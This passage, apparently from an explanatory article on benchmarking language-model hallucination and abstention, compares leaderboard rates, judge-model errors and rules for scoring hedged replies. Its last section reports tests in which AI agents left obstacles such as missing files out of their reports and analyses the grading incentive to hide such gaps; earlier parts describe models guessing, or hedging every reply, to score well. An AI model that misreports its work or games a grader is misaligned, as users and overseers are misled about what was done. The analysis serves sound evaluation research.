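| New | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70 |

Conversely, a model that knows very little can get an excellent rate by declining nearly every question. On a September 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. If a model with that rate answered 5% of questions correctly, it would answer about 1% wrongly and decline the other 94%.

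The hallucination rate is most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, and a hallucination rate of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis put Gemini's accuracy at 55%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and Gemini to about 23%. GPT-5.5 led on accuracy by 2 points, but Gemini's net score (correct minus wrong answers) was about 12 points higher.

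OpenAI's models have since become less prone to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without a loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but the company had removed many easy questions in between, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that this progress has reversed. Comparing the models at matched coverage would be fairer, but the published results give only one point per model.

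### Judges and their mistakes

Researchers usually have another language model decide whether each free-text reply is an answer, and if so whether it is right, because there are thousands of replies to grade. AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than most of the models it judges. On a human-labelled sample, Llama correctly judged whether a reply was an abstention 88% of the time.

If such a judge mislabels abstentions and answers at the same rate, it makes models look more alike than they are. With an error rate of one in eight, a model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions would appear to abstain on 80%, and one that abstains on 10% would appear to abstain on 20%. Errors that depend on a model's style are worse because they can change how the models rank. For example, a judge that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" will miss abstentions that take the form of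 a question to the user.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept wrong answers if they are long, even in maths. This bias further favours answering over abstaining.

Penalties for wrong answers magnify the judge's mistakes. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions, all correctly, and declines the rest should score 80. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of its answers, the model scores 76 with no penalty. With a penalty of 9, each rejected answer loses another 9 points, and the score drops to 40. The score falls below zero if the judge rejects more than 10% of the correct answers, whereas with a penalty of 3 it would have to reject more than 25%. The negative scores that Kalai and colleagues found at a penalty of 9 are therefore more sensitive to errors by the judge, GPT-4.1, than those at a penalty of 3.

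### Replies that hedge and then answer

Tests differ in how they classify replies such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1952". Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstention. Artificial Analysis puts partial answers in a separate category, where they earn no credit for accuracy but don't count as wrong.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose a model adds the same caveat to every reply and its best guess is right on 60 of 100 questions:

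| How the test counts a hedged reply | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an answer | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| As an abstention | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| As an answer if right, otherwise as an abstention | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The third rule makes a meaningless caveat look like perfect judgement, although it seems to treat honest doubt generously. A test avoids this if the judge sees the correct answer only after deciding whether the reply commits to one. The second rule has a similar weakness when researchers report only recall, because a model that hedges every answer scores 100%. Also reporting precision, or testing the model on answerable questions as over-refusal tests do, would expose this.

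Scoring the degree of doubt would be more informative. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, does this by reporting a *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this can't replace a count of invented answers. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible error if it is always right. Users who ignore a low stated confidence would also be better served by no answer. The three categories that Kalai and colleagues use don't handle hedged replies either, a problem they leave to future work.

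### Obstacles that agents leave out

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and then report to the user. An agent may be able to finish only part of a task. If someone asks for a summary of sales from three files and one is missing, the agent should summarise the other two and say which file is missing. This is abstaining on one part of the task. A report that doesn't mention the missing file misleads the user even if every number in it is correct.

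In November 2026, OpenAI tested its new models for such omissions. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the problem, but only where those instructions are present. This suggests, as with the system prompt in AbstentionBench, that the models often detect the obstacle but don't report it. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception", but an omission alone doesn't show an intention to deceive.

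The incentive resembles the one for guessing. Suppose a complete report earns 1 point and an honest report of partial work earns $a$. If the agent hides the gap, the grader notices with probability $d$ and subtracts $L$ points, and otherwise gives full credit. Hiding the gap earns $(1-d) - dL$ on average, so honesty pays only if

$$d > \frac{1-a}{1+L}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and no penalty, the grader has to catch more than 70% of hidden gaps for admitting a gap to score better on average than hiding it. That threshold falls to 35% with a penalty of 1 and to 7% with a penalty of 9. A grader that reads the final report without checking the files may catch very few. Automatic tests of the finished work catch more, but if they only pass or fail the whole task, $a$ is zero and admitting the gap earns nothing.
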